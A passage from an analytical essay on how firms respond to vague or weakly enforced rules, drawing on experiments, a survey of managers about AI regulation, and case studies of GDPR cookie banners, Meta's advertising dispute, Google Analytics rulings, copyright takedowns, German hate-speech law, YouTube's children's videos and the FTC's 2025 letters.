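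Other people's conduct affects compliance even when a rule is clear. In related experiments, participants followed arbitrary, costly rules to a surprising degree without enforcement, but they broke the rules more often when more of their peers did. When the researchers asked about hypothetical situations, this peer effect was strongest for speeding, weaker for tax evasion and absent for littering. If companies behave the same way, one prominent developer that openly treats a rule as unenforced could change how others behave, even if officials say nothing.

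### Managers who read about AI rules

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) studied business managers rather than students. They randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI regulations and asked them about AI adoption, budgets and hiring. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers come from what the managers read, not from the kind of company they worked for.

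The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports that managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, and were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training staff or buying AI software. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* explains that the researchers also asked about labour issues, which the published version does not list among the concerns that rose.

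In the working paper, information about regulation reduced adoption in small firms and was more likely to reduce their innovative activity. It increased plans to file patents in healthcare and pharmaceuticals but reduced them in retail. Small firms might hold back because they cannot spread the cost of compliance over many sales, or because they have no lawyers to explain what a proposal means. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

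The same difficulty affects the main result. Reading about a proposed rule may lead a manager to expect higher costs, feel less sure about what the law will be, and think about new ethical problems. Any of these could reduce interest in AI. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers would have to show two groups the same obligation, worded clearly for one and vaguely for the other. The extra spending on strategy is also hard to interpret, since it could pay for real safeguards or for documents that change nothing.

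The managers' answers were also not binding. Most of them would have been deciding whether to use AI, not whether to build it, and they answered in 2019, before most offices used chatbots. The experiment is best read as evidence that a proposal alone can change managers' stated budgets and plans.

### Developers given an AI policy

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested people closer to the work of building AI, 194 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had some experience in industry or research; 63% had worked or interned in data science and 51% in software engineering. Each spent about eight hours designing explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that uses AI to detect diabetic eye disease. They had to write a general guide to the system and an explanation of an individual diagnosis.

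In one semester, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of a policy. Some versions contained only one sentence, adapted from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that asked for plain-language documentation. Others added a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and how to report harm. The stated purpose was either to protect people's dignity or to help humans work with AI, or no purpose was given. The students had to assess their own compliance, but their marks did not depend on it.

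The level of detail and the stated purpose made little difference. Students in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, even though only the detailed version required it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the system, which every version required. They seem to have written what came naturally to them. Many claimed to have complied when they clearly had not.

The following semester, 70 other students received the detailed policy, and this time compliance counted towards their marks. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but was often still low. Only 20% disclosed the personal data that the system used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. The quality of the explanations hardly improved. The researchers judged that a patient would need to know about machine learning to understand 88% of the individual explanations in the ungraded version, and 86% in the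 graded one. Only four individual explanations met the policy's standard of an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old.

The two groups differed in more than marking. The second group had not been randomly assigned, and its assignment specified that the explanations were for nurses and patients, which the earlier students had to work out for themselves. However, compliance with the duty to name the responsible organisation did not improve, and the researchers had left that duty out of the second policy, which supports the view that marking caused the rise.

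Clearer wording did little by itself. In the economic models, a firm can always be more cautious by spending more, but many of these students didn't know how to write for a patient, and the threat of a lower mark could not fix that. Marking mostly produced symbolic compliance, with solutions that met the wording of a requirement but missed its purpose. But it did lead some students to consider how nurses would use the device, because they could not complete the sections on harms and reporting by describing the model alone.

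The models also depend on firms noticing when a rule is unclear. These students rarely mentioned any difficulty in interpreting the policy, even though terms such as "dignity" can be read in many ways. They complained mainly about having to write simply, and one thought engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead. People who don't notice ambiguity can't respond to it with extra caution. A company's lawyers are more likely to notice it, and a real product team could hire a designer or talk to patients. The experiment is therefore probably a better guide to small teams without specialist help than to large laboratories.

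### Testing a contradiction between officials

In all these experiments, participants' uncertainty came from a single source, either a variable threshold, a hidden inspection plan or an unclear text. None gave participants two officials who disagreed. The Santa Barbara game comes closest, because participants did not know which of two penalty regimes would apply. But they knew that each was equally likely, and both regimes punished the same act. When a minister contradicts a statute, nobody tells developers the odds that either will prevail, and the conflict may be over whether the act is an offence at all.

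The difference matters because, as in the earlier example of a minister who contradicts a statute, two incompatible standards should make a firm switch suddenly from one to the other. An experiment could test this by giving participants both standards, varying the odds that each will be enforced, and recording whether their choices cluster at the two levels the standards set. The erratic choices at Jena suggest that the switch would be less abrupt, with some participants following the minister well before the odds justified it and others refusing long after. Some might also choose a level in between as a compromise.

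## What firms did under European data protection law

Like the participants at Jena, companies under the GDPR face a loosely worded standard and a penalty for missing it. Since May 2018 a company may process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or the needs of a contract. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and privacy notices must use clear and plain language. The regulation does not specify what these phrases mean for the buttons on a web page. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

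Each member state has a data protection authority, an independent regulator that applies the GDPR there. If a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead. The others can object, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, then settles the dispute. The authorities differ in size. CEPA, a think tank, counts around 1,200 staff at the German authorities, compared with an average of 50 at the Belgian, Croatian and Romanian ones. Researchers can therefore compare firms that face the same text but different regulators. They can also observe much of what these firms do from outside, because any browser shows a site's consent banner and the outside companies it contacts.

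### Consent banners

Cookies are small files that let a website or an advertiser recognise a returning visitor. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before storing any cookie that the service does not strictly need, and the GDPR raised the standard for that consent.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 consent banners from the five leading suppliers, collected in September 2019 by searching the 10,000 most visited websites in Britain. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. The paper also summarises a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who checked the signal that banners send to advertisers. On 12.3% of 1,426 sites, the banner reported consent before the visitor had made a choice. They reviewed 560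 sites more closely and found at least one violation on 54%.

Ambiguous rules explain little of this. The GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes, and the British regulator had told websites that banners emphasizing "agree" over "reject" do not comply. Money is a more likely motive. In an experiment with 40 participants, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A reject button costs little to install, but a site that depends on targeted advertising loses income by offering one.

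Breaches were also common where the law leaves more to judgement. Santos and Rossi (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, examined about 400 banners on popular English-language sites and judged that 89% broke the law. About 61% described their purposes too vaguely, for example as "user experience enhancement". The GDPR does not say how specific a purpose must be, so some of these sites may have believed they complied.

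Cookie banners have slowly improved since then. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The method caught only about half of the banners the researchers found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found no notice on 49% of 2,061 sites. The paper counts every missing notice as a violation, although a site that sets only strictly necessary cookies does not need consent.

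Evidence from France suggests that fines changed what websites did more than guidance or a deadline. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and ended its grace period in March 2021. Dimova and colleagues saw no rise in reject buttons after either date comparable to the one that followed the fines. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners lacked a reject button beside the accept button. By March 2022, about 16% more French sites had a reject option, and a further 22% or so added one by September, after Google had announced a new banner design.

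Campaigners had a similar effect on the sites they targeted. In May 2021 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, contacted 500 websites about faults in their banners, which came from the supplier OneTrust. By August, 42% had fixed the faults.

Across 23 countries, however, guidance seems to matter more than enforcement. The share of banners with a reject option correlates at 0.62 with whether the national authority had published guidance on banners, and at 0.42 with the number of cases it had brought. Guidance may not be the cause, since countries that publish it may also have well-staffed authorities and a public that cares about privacy, which would raise compliance anyway. Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61%. Its authority had published guidance and brought 15 cases, but had no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded guidance or cases,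 which Dimova and colleagues suggest was a spillover from changes elsewhere.

Regulators also contradicted each other about the buttons on consent banners. The CNIL says refusing must be as easy as accepting, while the Italian authority wrote that a visitor's first action must aim at giving consent and "may never consist in refusing such consent". A company with sites in both countries could not safely use the same design for both. Yet 38% of Italian banners had a reject option in 2024, compared with an average of 32%. The count includes reject buttons on a banner's second page, so it cannot show whether Italian sites moved the button there to follow their regulator.

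### Outside trackers

Most websites load services from other companies, such as advertising networks, visitor counters and video players, and many of these services collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. The average site used 14.5 outside suppliers just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the fall came in the few days around the deadline, so most sites had waited until the last moment.

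By the end of the year the average had returned to its earlier level. Advertising suppliers, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% and were still 6% below their starting point. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) reports a similar fall and rebound in tracking on European news sites.

The law did not change during those months, but firms could see that regulators were not issuing fines. The CNIL imposed the first GDPR-era penalties on websites for cookies only in December 2020. Johnson and colleagues suggest that weaker expectations of enforcement contributed to the rebound. If so, some firms were treating the rule as unenforced. The researchers could not observe those expectations, however, and other causes contributed. Use of outside suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year, which could account for a fifth of the recovery. New consent tools account for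 less than 2%. Only a third of the broken connections resumed, so most of the growth came from suppliers new to the site. This fits ordinary business growth at least as well as it fits reduced fear of enforcement.

The size of the possible fine had a more distinctive effect. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked as large a fine as any other site with the same revenue, while earning little from Europe. Websites aimed at people outside the EU, which the GDPR does not bind, also reduced their connections to suppliers, according to an abstract published by Competition Policy International for a study of more than 110,000 sites. They may have overcomplied, or found it easier to run one version of a site everywhere.

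Few sites took the most cautious course of blocking European visitors altogether. Johnson and colleagues found 42 in their sample, about 0.15%, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. They may have missed some, because they checked for blocking by hand only where a site's behaviour had changed oddly.

### Apps, investment and new products

Withdrawal was much more common among mobile apps. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a modest legal bill could make one not worth keeping, even if the law were perfectly clear.

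Investment also fell. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture funding for young technology firms in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, European firms closed fewer deals and raised less money, especially if they were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. According to a PR Newswire release on an early version of the analysis, monthly deals fell by 26.1% and the average sum raised per deal fell by 33.8%. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison exaggerates the loss, because the same shift lowered the European figures and raised the American ones.

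Legislators adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it took effect. Firms knew least about how regulators would interpret it during those two years, so investors should have hesitated then if ambiguity had been the main deterrent. Jia, Jin and Wagman found considerably smaller effects on investment in that period than after the law took effect. Investors may have ignored the law until the deadline, but costs that began on that date explain the pattern more simply.

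A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examined American investors in European firms. A summary by ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, gives a 13% reduction, based on nearly 100,000 deals. Uncertainty may explain the reduction, since distant investors may find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with a vague law, but they may also have expected lower profits.

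Some of that pessimism would have been justified. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of profits and 2% of sales. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT companies showed no significant decline. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and also found that compliance costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) measured a 12% fall in both page views and revenue from European users at 1,084 online firms. Part of that fall reflects missing data, because visitors who refuse tracking are not counted.

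The shift from radical to incremental innovation fits an uncertainty explanation better than the other findings do. Regulators and courts have usually said nothing about a product without precedent, whereas a firm that improves an existing product can copy what regulators have already accepted from others. American medical devices show the same pattern. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe a study in which the first device in a new category took about a third longer to win approval than later ones, and the delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance. Cost could also explain the shift, because a new product needs more legal work.

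### One law, different regulators

The German evidence comes closest to separating the effect of the signal from the effect of the cost, because 16 state authorities with very different budgets enforce the same regulation, each on the firms in its own state. For *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024) collected more than 585,000 privacy policies that over 75,000 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021.

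The GDPR requires privacy policies to disclose a list of items and to be easy to read. Readability is a matter of opinion, so breaches of the disclosure requirement are easier to detect. In the researchers' model, a regulator with the budget to check only one requirement therefore tends to check disclosure, and firms anticipate this and neglect readability. A better-funded regulator can check both, so firms in its state should write more readable policies but disclose no more than others.

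The policies mostly fit the model. After May 2018, they covered about 50% more topics and included almost 80% more text disclosing how firms use data. Readability changed little, with one standard index worsening by 4% and another improving by 0.4%. The longer policies were no easier to understand, which resembles symbolic compliance with the transparency rule.

The authorities' budgets made no significant difference to disclosure. Readability on the first index declined slightly less in states with better-funded authorities. In 2018 budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm, and the estimate implies that going from the lowest to the highest would have reduced the 4% decline by somewhat less than one percentage point. This effect is significant only at the 10% level and does not appear on the second index.

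Ganglmair and colleagues use these comparisons to argue that cost alone does not explain how readable firms made their policies. Plain German should cost about as much to write in one state as in another, so cost cannot easily explain a difference between states. The policies that were hardest to read before 2018 became more readable, while the most readable ones became less so. If cost were the obstacle, the researchers would have expected the firms already good at plain writing to improve most.

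This is evidence about expected enforcement. All 16 authorities applied the same vague words, so comparing them cannot show what a clearer rule would have done. Comparing the two duties gives better evidence on that question, since firms met the precise duty and largely neglected the vague duty to write readably. But readability is also harder to achieve, as the students who wrote for patients found, which may explain some of the neglect.

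Johnson and colleagues made a rougher comparison across the EU, using a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 organisations how strict their national regulator was. Sites under strict regulators cut fewer suppliers in May 2018 than sites under lax ones, and later added fewer back. The differences are modest, and the survey was ten years old by May 2018. One explanation they offer is that firms under lax regulators expected enforcement mainly when the public was paying attention, so they reacted more to the publicity around the deadline.

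The cost explanation accounts well for the lost apps and investment, and for firms' reluctance to offer a reject button. Expected enforcement helps explain when firms changed their conduct and, to a small extent, where. Little of the measured behaviour can be explained only by ambiguous rules. Audits record what firms did but not why, so researchers have interviewed privacy officers to try to learn the reasons.

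### Meta's legal basis for advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced regulators who directly contradicted each other. Before the GDPR took effect, the company relied on users' consent to show them ads based on their behaviour. In 2018 it changed its terms of service and claimed that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, so anyone who wanted an account had to accept the advertising. The privacy group noyb complained on the day the GDPR took effect.

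Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission led the case. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board published guidelines under which a contract for an online service does not generally justify behavioural advertising. In its draft decisions of October 2021, the Irish regulator nevertheless accepted that Meta could rely on the contract, reasoning that personalised advertising was part of the service that users signed up for. It criticised Meta for explaining itself poorly and proposed a fine of at most €36 million over Facebook.

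Ten other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the Board decided against Meta on the contract question. The Irish regulator had to adopt that conclusion, and in January 2023 it announced fines of €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram and gave the company three months to comply. The Facebook fine had risen almost sixfold since the draft decision. A company that had followed its lead regulator's reading would have been wrong. The Irish regulator also sued to annul the Board's instruction to open a wider investigation of Meta, and lost in January 2025.

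In April 2023 Meta moved its personalised advertising to another legal basis, "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. Users could object by filling in a form. In July the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case that had begun with the German competition authority. It held that this basis did not justify personalised advertising without consent either. Ten days later Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned such advertising on Facebook and Instagram, with a fine of one million kroner a day if Meta did not comply. On 1 August Meta announced that it would ask for consent, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

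In November 2023 Meta offered users a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying at least €9.99 a month to see no advertisements. In its July judgment the Court had mentioned an alternative for "an appropriate fee", so the offer had some support. In April 2024 the Board advised that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. The dispute then continued largely under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms.

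Meta kept its personalised advertising through more than five years of this dispute, and gave up each legal basis only after a ruling or a ban had made it very hard to defend. Its motive was the cost of complying. Meta's revenue in Europe exceeded $25 billion in 2022, and the fines of January 2023 were less than 2% of that. The regulators' disagreement also gave Meta a respectable argument for waiting, because the authority in charge of the case agreed with it on the central point until December 2022. A clear ruling in 2018 would not have removed the motive, but it would have forced Meta to choose much earlier between openly defying the ruling and running a less profitable service.

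### Google Analytics and transfers to the United States

In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which companies sent personal data from the EU to the United States, because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans adequately. The judgment, known as Schrems II, still allowed companies to use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, but only if the data was safe in practice. The court did not name the products that failed this test.

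noyb then filed 101 complaints against websites that used Google Analytics, a free tool for counting and studying visitors, or Facebook Connect, a login service. In December 2021 the Austrian authority ruled that one site's use of Google Analytics was unlawful. Orrick's *The Austrian Data Protection Authority Groundbreaking Google Analytics Decision* (2022) sets out its reasoning. The contract clauses did not bind American authorities, and encryption did not help because Google held the key. The French and Italian authorities reached similar conclusions in February and June 2022, in decisions that Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, dates and compares.

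These rulings did not ban the tool across Europe. Orrick pointed out that the Austrian decision covered only Austria, rested on one set of facts and could be appealed. The Dutch authority only warned that it might forbid the tool later, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In March 2022 the EU and the United States announced an agreement in principle on a replacement for Privacy Shield, without details. The Jordan Times' *How European rulings imperil flagship Google product* reported that firms could either pay for a compliant alternative or wait for Google, the regulators or the politicians to solve the problem.

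Most firms waited. *How GDPR-driven bans affect the use of Google Analytics in Europe*, by the web-data company Dataprovider.com, tracked about 1.7 million sites that had Google Analytics or a related Google tool installed around the time of the rulings. The last column of the table divides the share of sites that removed the tool by the length of the period.

| Country | Ruling | Sites tracked | Period | Kept the tool | Removed it, per month |
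|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | December 2021 | 167,963 | January 2022 to March 2023 | 66% | 2.4 percentage points |
| France | February 2022 | 900,876 | December 2021 to March 2023 | 74% | 1.7 percentage points |
| Italy | June 2022 | 653,321 | May 2022 to March 2023 | 82% | 1.8 percentage points |

Austrian sites left Google somewhat faster than the others. The gap between France and Italy comes from the shorter Italian period. The figures probably overstate the effect of the rulings, because websites often change their software anyway and Dataprovider.com did not track a country without a ruling for comparison. Leaving Google did not necessarily solve the legal problem, because most of the French and Italian sites that changed supplier chose Adobe, another American company.

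Ambiguity about enforcement is the simplest explanation for why firms kept using Google Analytics. A website owner in Vienna or Paris could read that the national authority considered the tool unlawful, but noyb had complained about only 101 sites across Europe. The chance that a regulator would pursue any particular owner was far below the 10% at which Raskolnikov's simulated firms begin to evade the law. Google Analytics is also free, and the alternatives usually are not. The American agreement gave owners a further reason to wait, because they could expect the legal question to be settled soon.

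In July 2023, the European Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which allows transfers to American companies that sign up to its rules. Sites that had waited could now use Google Analytics without the old objection, though the approval did not excuse their earlier use of it. The Swedish authority fined companies over Google Analytics that same month. PPC Land reported that in August 2024 the Dutch authority reprimanded the food-delivery company Takeaway.com for transfers between August 2020 and September 2023. A reprimand carries no fine, so the company paid little in penalties for four years of delay.

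In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework remained in force in 2026 while the case was pending, according to *Schrems III*, a post by Clickport, a company that sells a European alternative to Google Analytics. The Court of Justice annulled both earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. Clickport notes that some law firms are telling clients that transfers are valid for now but that they should prepare for another annulment.

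## What firms did under platform law

Website owners who kept Google Analytics risked a penalty for their own conduct, but online platforms can also be penalized for what their users post. Platforms therefore have to judge whether videos and comments are lawful, sometimes thousands of times a day. Removing a post is usually safer for the platform, because leaving it up can lead to a lawsuit or a fine, while users whose lawful posts are removed rarely have a practical way to get compensation.

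### Copyright notices in the United States

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, protects online services from liability when their users infringe copyright. In return, a service must promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends it a notice. The user can object with a counter-notice, and if the owner does not sue within ten days, the service may restore the material. This procedure is fairly clear, but there is doubt about individual posts, especially whether they count as fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

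*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on confidential surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen services and notice senders. The researchers also hand-checked a random sample of the more than 108 million requests that an archive had received over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the material did not match the work that the sender named, and about 7% raised a question of fair use. In a separate sample of notices about Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions, though one person had sent more than half of them. The researchers found no counter-notices in either sample.

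The samples show what senders asked for, but not what Google removed. In the interviews, most services said they took material down when they were unsure about a claim, and four removed everything senders asked them to. One provider described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". These are the services' own accounts. Google helped fund the research, although the researchers write that it neither directed them nor saw the results before publication.

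American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while someone who sends a false notice owes only the damages the victim can prove. If a service would earn $10 by keeping a disputed video but could owe the full $150,000, keeping it pays only when the chance that the owner will sue and win is below one in 15,000. Larkfield, the invented hiring-software company, was willing to break the law at any risk below 20%.

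The economic models don't fully explain platforms' caution. Calfee and Craswell's railway bears the loss itself when it becomes more cautious and runs fewer trains, but much of the loss from a more cautious platform falls on users whose posts disappear, so the platform has less reason to limit its caution. Services that depended on loyal communities of contributors had more to lose and were more willing to contest doubtful notices. Even so, one service that asked senders to reconsider removed the material if they refused.

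A clearer definition of fair use would therefore not end mistaken removals, because a service that accepts every notice without review does not check whether the use was fair. Urban and colleagues recommended changing the incentives as well, by raising the penalty for bogus notices and reforming the damages that services fear.

### Hate speech in Germany

Germany adopted its Network Enforcement Act in 2017 after failing to get platforms to regulate themselves (Heldt 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). The law required large platforms to run complaints procedures and remove "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million for violations. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* treats the law as an example of a wider method, in which a state restricts speech by pressuring the companies that carry it. Critics expected platforms to delete lawful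 posts to be safe.

Researchers disagree about whether platforms deleted too much under Germany's NetzDG law. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* found no flood of complaints and no pattern of platforms deleting content before assessing it. Facebook removed 21.2% of the content that users complained about under the law, and Twitter removed 10.8%. Leuzinger, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes a review of several thousand deleted comments and argues that platforms would rather delete slightly too much than risk a large fine. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms* reports the main finding of the same review, that most of the deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden were legal.

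Neither result settles the question. The same removal rate can hide too many removals or too few. Suppose users complain about 100 posts and the platform removes 21. If only five were illegal, it removed at least 16 lawful posts, and if 40 were illegal, it left at least 19 illegal posts online. The review of deleted comments does not separate the effect of hate speech law from that of the platforms' own rules, under which they would delete many lawful comments anyway. The pattern also appeared in France and Sweden, where the German act did not apply, so that act cannot be the whole explanation. Fear of other laws might be, since in 2022 the EU adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to remove illegal content and limit certain risks.

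The Counter Extremism Project also found that Facebook made it difficult to file a complaint under the German act and preferred to remove posts under its own vaguely worded community standards. This may have been a way to avoid the legal ambiguity, since a moderator who applies only Facebook's rules does not have to interpret German criminal law. Removing posts this way also makes overcompliance much harder to measure, because the company records the removals as ordinary breaches of its own terms.

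*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) found that hate speech in German tweets about migration became less frequent and less intense after the law, relative to a comparison group that the law did not affect. The drop could come from Twitter's deletions or from users writing more carefully, and we cannot tell from it how many of the missing tweets were lawful.

### Children's videos on YouTube

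The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids online services aimed at children under 13 from collecting their personal information without a parent's verified consent. In September 2019 YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had broken this law by collecting data from children who watched videos. From January 2020, creators had to declare which videos were "made for kids". YouTube's software also looked for signs of children's content such as toys, songs and child actors, all of which can appear in videos for adults. The FTC told creators they could owe up to $42,530 for each children's video they failed to label, if YouTube's software missed it too.

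Creators therefore risked a large penalty if they failed to label a children's video as made for kids, a loosely defined category. But the label also cost them revenue, because YouTube turned off personalised advertising on labelled videos, along with comments, notifications and personalised recommendations. One creator's advertising prices fell by 73%.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared 697 channels that had made only children's videos, and 597 that had made some, with 3,772 that had made none. Relative to the last group, the children's channels released 18% fewer videos after the change and had 20% fewer views. The published version also reports that the share of original material in their videos fell by 9%. About 17.5% of the children's channels released nothing in 2020, compared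 with 5.1% of those without children's videos. Because the researchers selected channels that were still among the most popular in 2021, they probably missed some of the worst affected.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the fall to lost advertising revenue and weaker recommendations, and the differences between the groups support this explanation. A channel devoted to nursery rhymes had little doubt about its label, whereas a channel that mixed cartoons with family entertainment had many borderline videos. The mixed channels cut their output by 16%, slightly less than the children's channels, and only 4.9% of them stopped. If doubt had been the main deterrent, they should have cut back the most. They did reduce the share of their videos that were made for kids by about a third, but this may be due to doubt about the label, the higher prices that advertisers paid for other videos, or both.

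YouTube's response looks more like overcompliance. The privacy rules let a service use some data to personalise content without a parent's consent, as long as it does not use the data for behavioural advertising. YouTube nevertheless removed all personalisation from children's videos, for creators worldwide and for adult viewers too. Not all of this caution was voluntary. Collins explains in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of YouTube's obligations under the settlement went beyond the law.

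Creators could still fail to label children's videos. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had done so, according to Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement*. The FTC's position is that posting such videos on a channel designated for adults can break the law. Even so, creators had much less room to ignore the rule than the European website owners who let outside trackers return after 2018, because YouTube itself switched off the advertising once a video was labeled.

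### The FTC's letters

On 21 August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to technology firms about encryption and censorship. The FTC's press release lists 14 recipients, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X, although TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands* (2025) counted 13. Ferguson named three foreign laws: the EU's DSA, Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful content, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which lets the government demand access to data.

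In the letter, which the FTC published in full, Ferguson applied the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in four steps:

1. A company that promises secure communications and then weakens its encryption for a foreign government may deceive its customers.
2. It may deceive them further if it does not prominently disclose the reason.
3. Americans do not expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power, so doing so may also be deceptive.
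4. Even without deception, it may be unfair to apply a foreign country's requirements to consumers outside that country.

The encryption argument has the firmer legal basis. Ferguson cited earlier cases against companies that broke security promises, including Zoom, which the FTC had accused of advertising stronger encryption than it provided. The letter cited no earlier case for the censorship argument, and it used words such as "may" and "might" throughout. It asked companies to arrange a meeting by 28 August to explain how they would meet their American obligations. A cautious lawyer would read the letter as a sign of the FTC's priorities, while a sceptical one would note that no court had endorsed it.

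The demand for disclosure creates the sharpest conflict. According to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*, a company that reveals a secret order to provide access commits a crime under the Investigatory Powers Act. The FTC could therefore bring a case against a company that weakened Americans' security under such an order without telling them, while Britain could prosecute the company for disclosing the order.

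The governments' positions on censorship are easier to reconcile. LaPresse's *Digital, EU at US Congress* (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote to the US Congress that the DSA applies only to services provided within the EU. British law likewise does not require platforms to restrict what users in other countries see, according to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026). Ferguson objected to foreign rules that reach Americans, so separate regional rules could in principle satisfy all three governments.

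### One rulebook or several

Whether platforms can run separate rules for each country is disputed. Republican staff argue in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) that moderation rules effectively have to be global, because separate rules require a platform to know where every user is, users can disguise their location, and the extra work is costly. The committee obtained internal documents showing that TikTok rewrote its worldwide guidelines in 2023 and 2024, mainly to comply with the DSA. In 2023 emails, Google staff described participation in a supposedly voluntary EU code on disinformation as effectively mandatory.

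The documents are good evidence that a European law changed what one platform allowed worldwide, but weaker evidence that the Commission demanded this. In one passage, the staff quote a Commission workshop's advice to review "[global] community guidelines", but they added the word "global" themselves. The House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* had already accused the committee's first report, which Ferguson cites in the letter, of distorting the law. YouTube's worldwide changes to children's videos show that an American rule can also change what a platform does in other countries.

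Some of the pressure came from officials whose authority was unclear. In August 2024, before X's owner, Elon Musk, interviewed Donald Trump live, Thierry Breton sent Musk a letter. Breton, then the European commissioner responsible for the DSA, warned that he would use every available power if the broadcast had harmful effects in Europe. The Commission later played down the letter, saying it had not been approved, and Breton resigned soon afterwards. X could not easily tell whether the warning reflected the Commission's enforcement policy.

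Little public evidence links any company's later conduct to Ferguson's letter, but the advice companies received is easier to trace. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, told clients to be cautious about applying uniform policies worldwide, to disclose, where legally allowed, any changes a foreign government had required, and to check that their promises matched their practice. Following this advice would push a company towards separate regional policies, but it could also meet much of the advice by rewriting its privacy notice.

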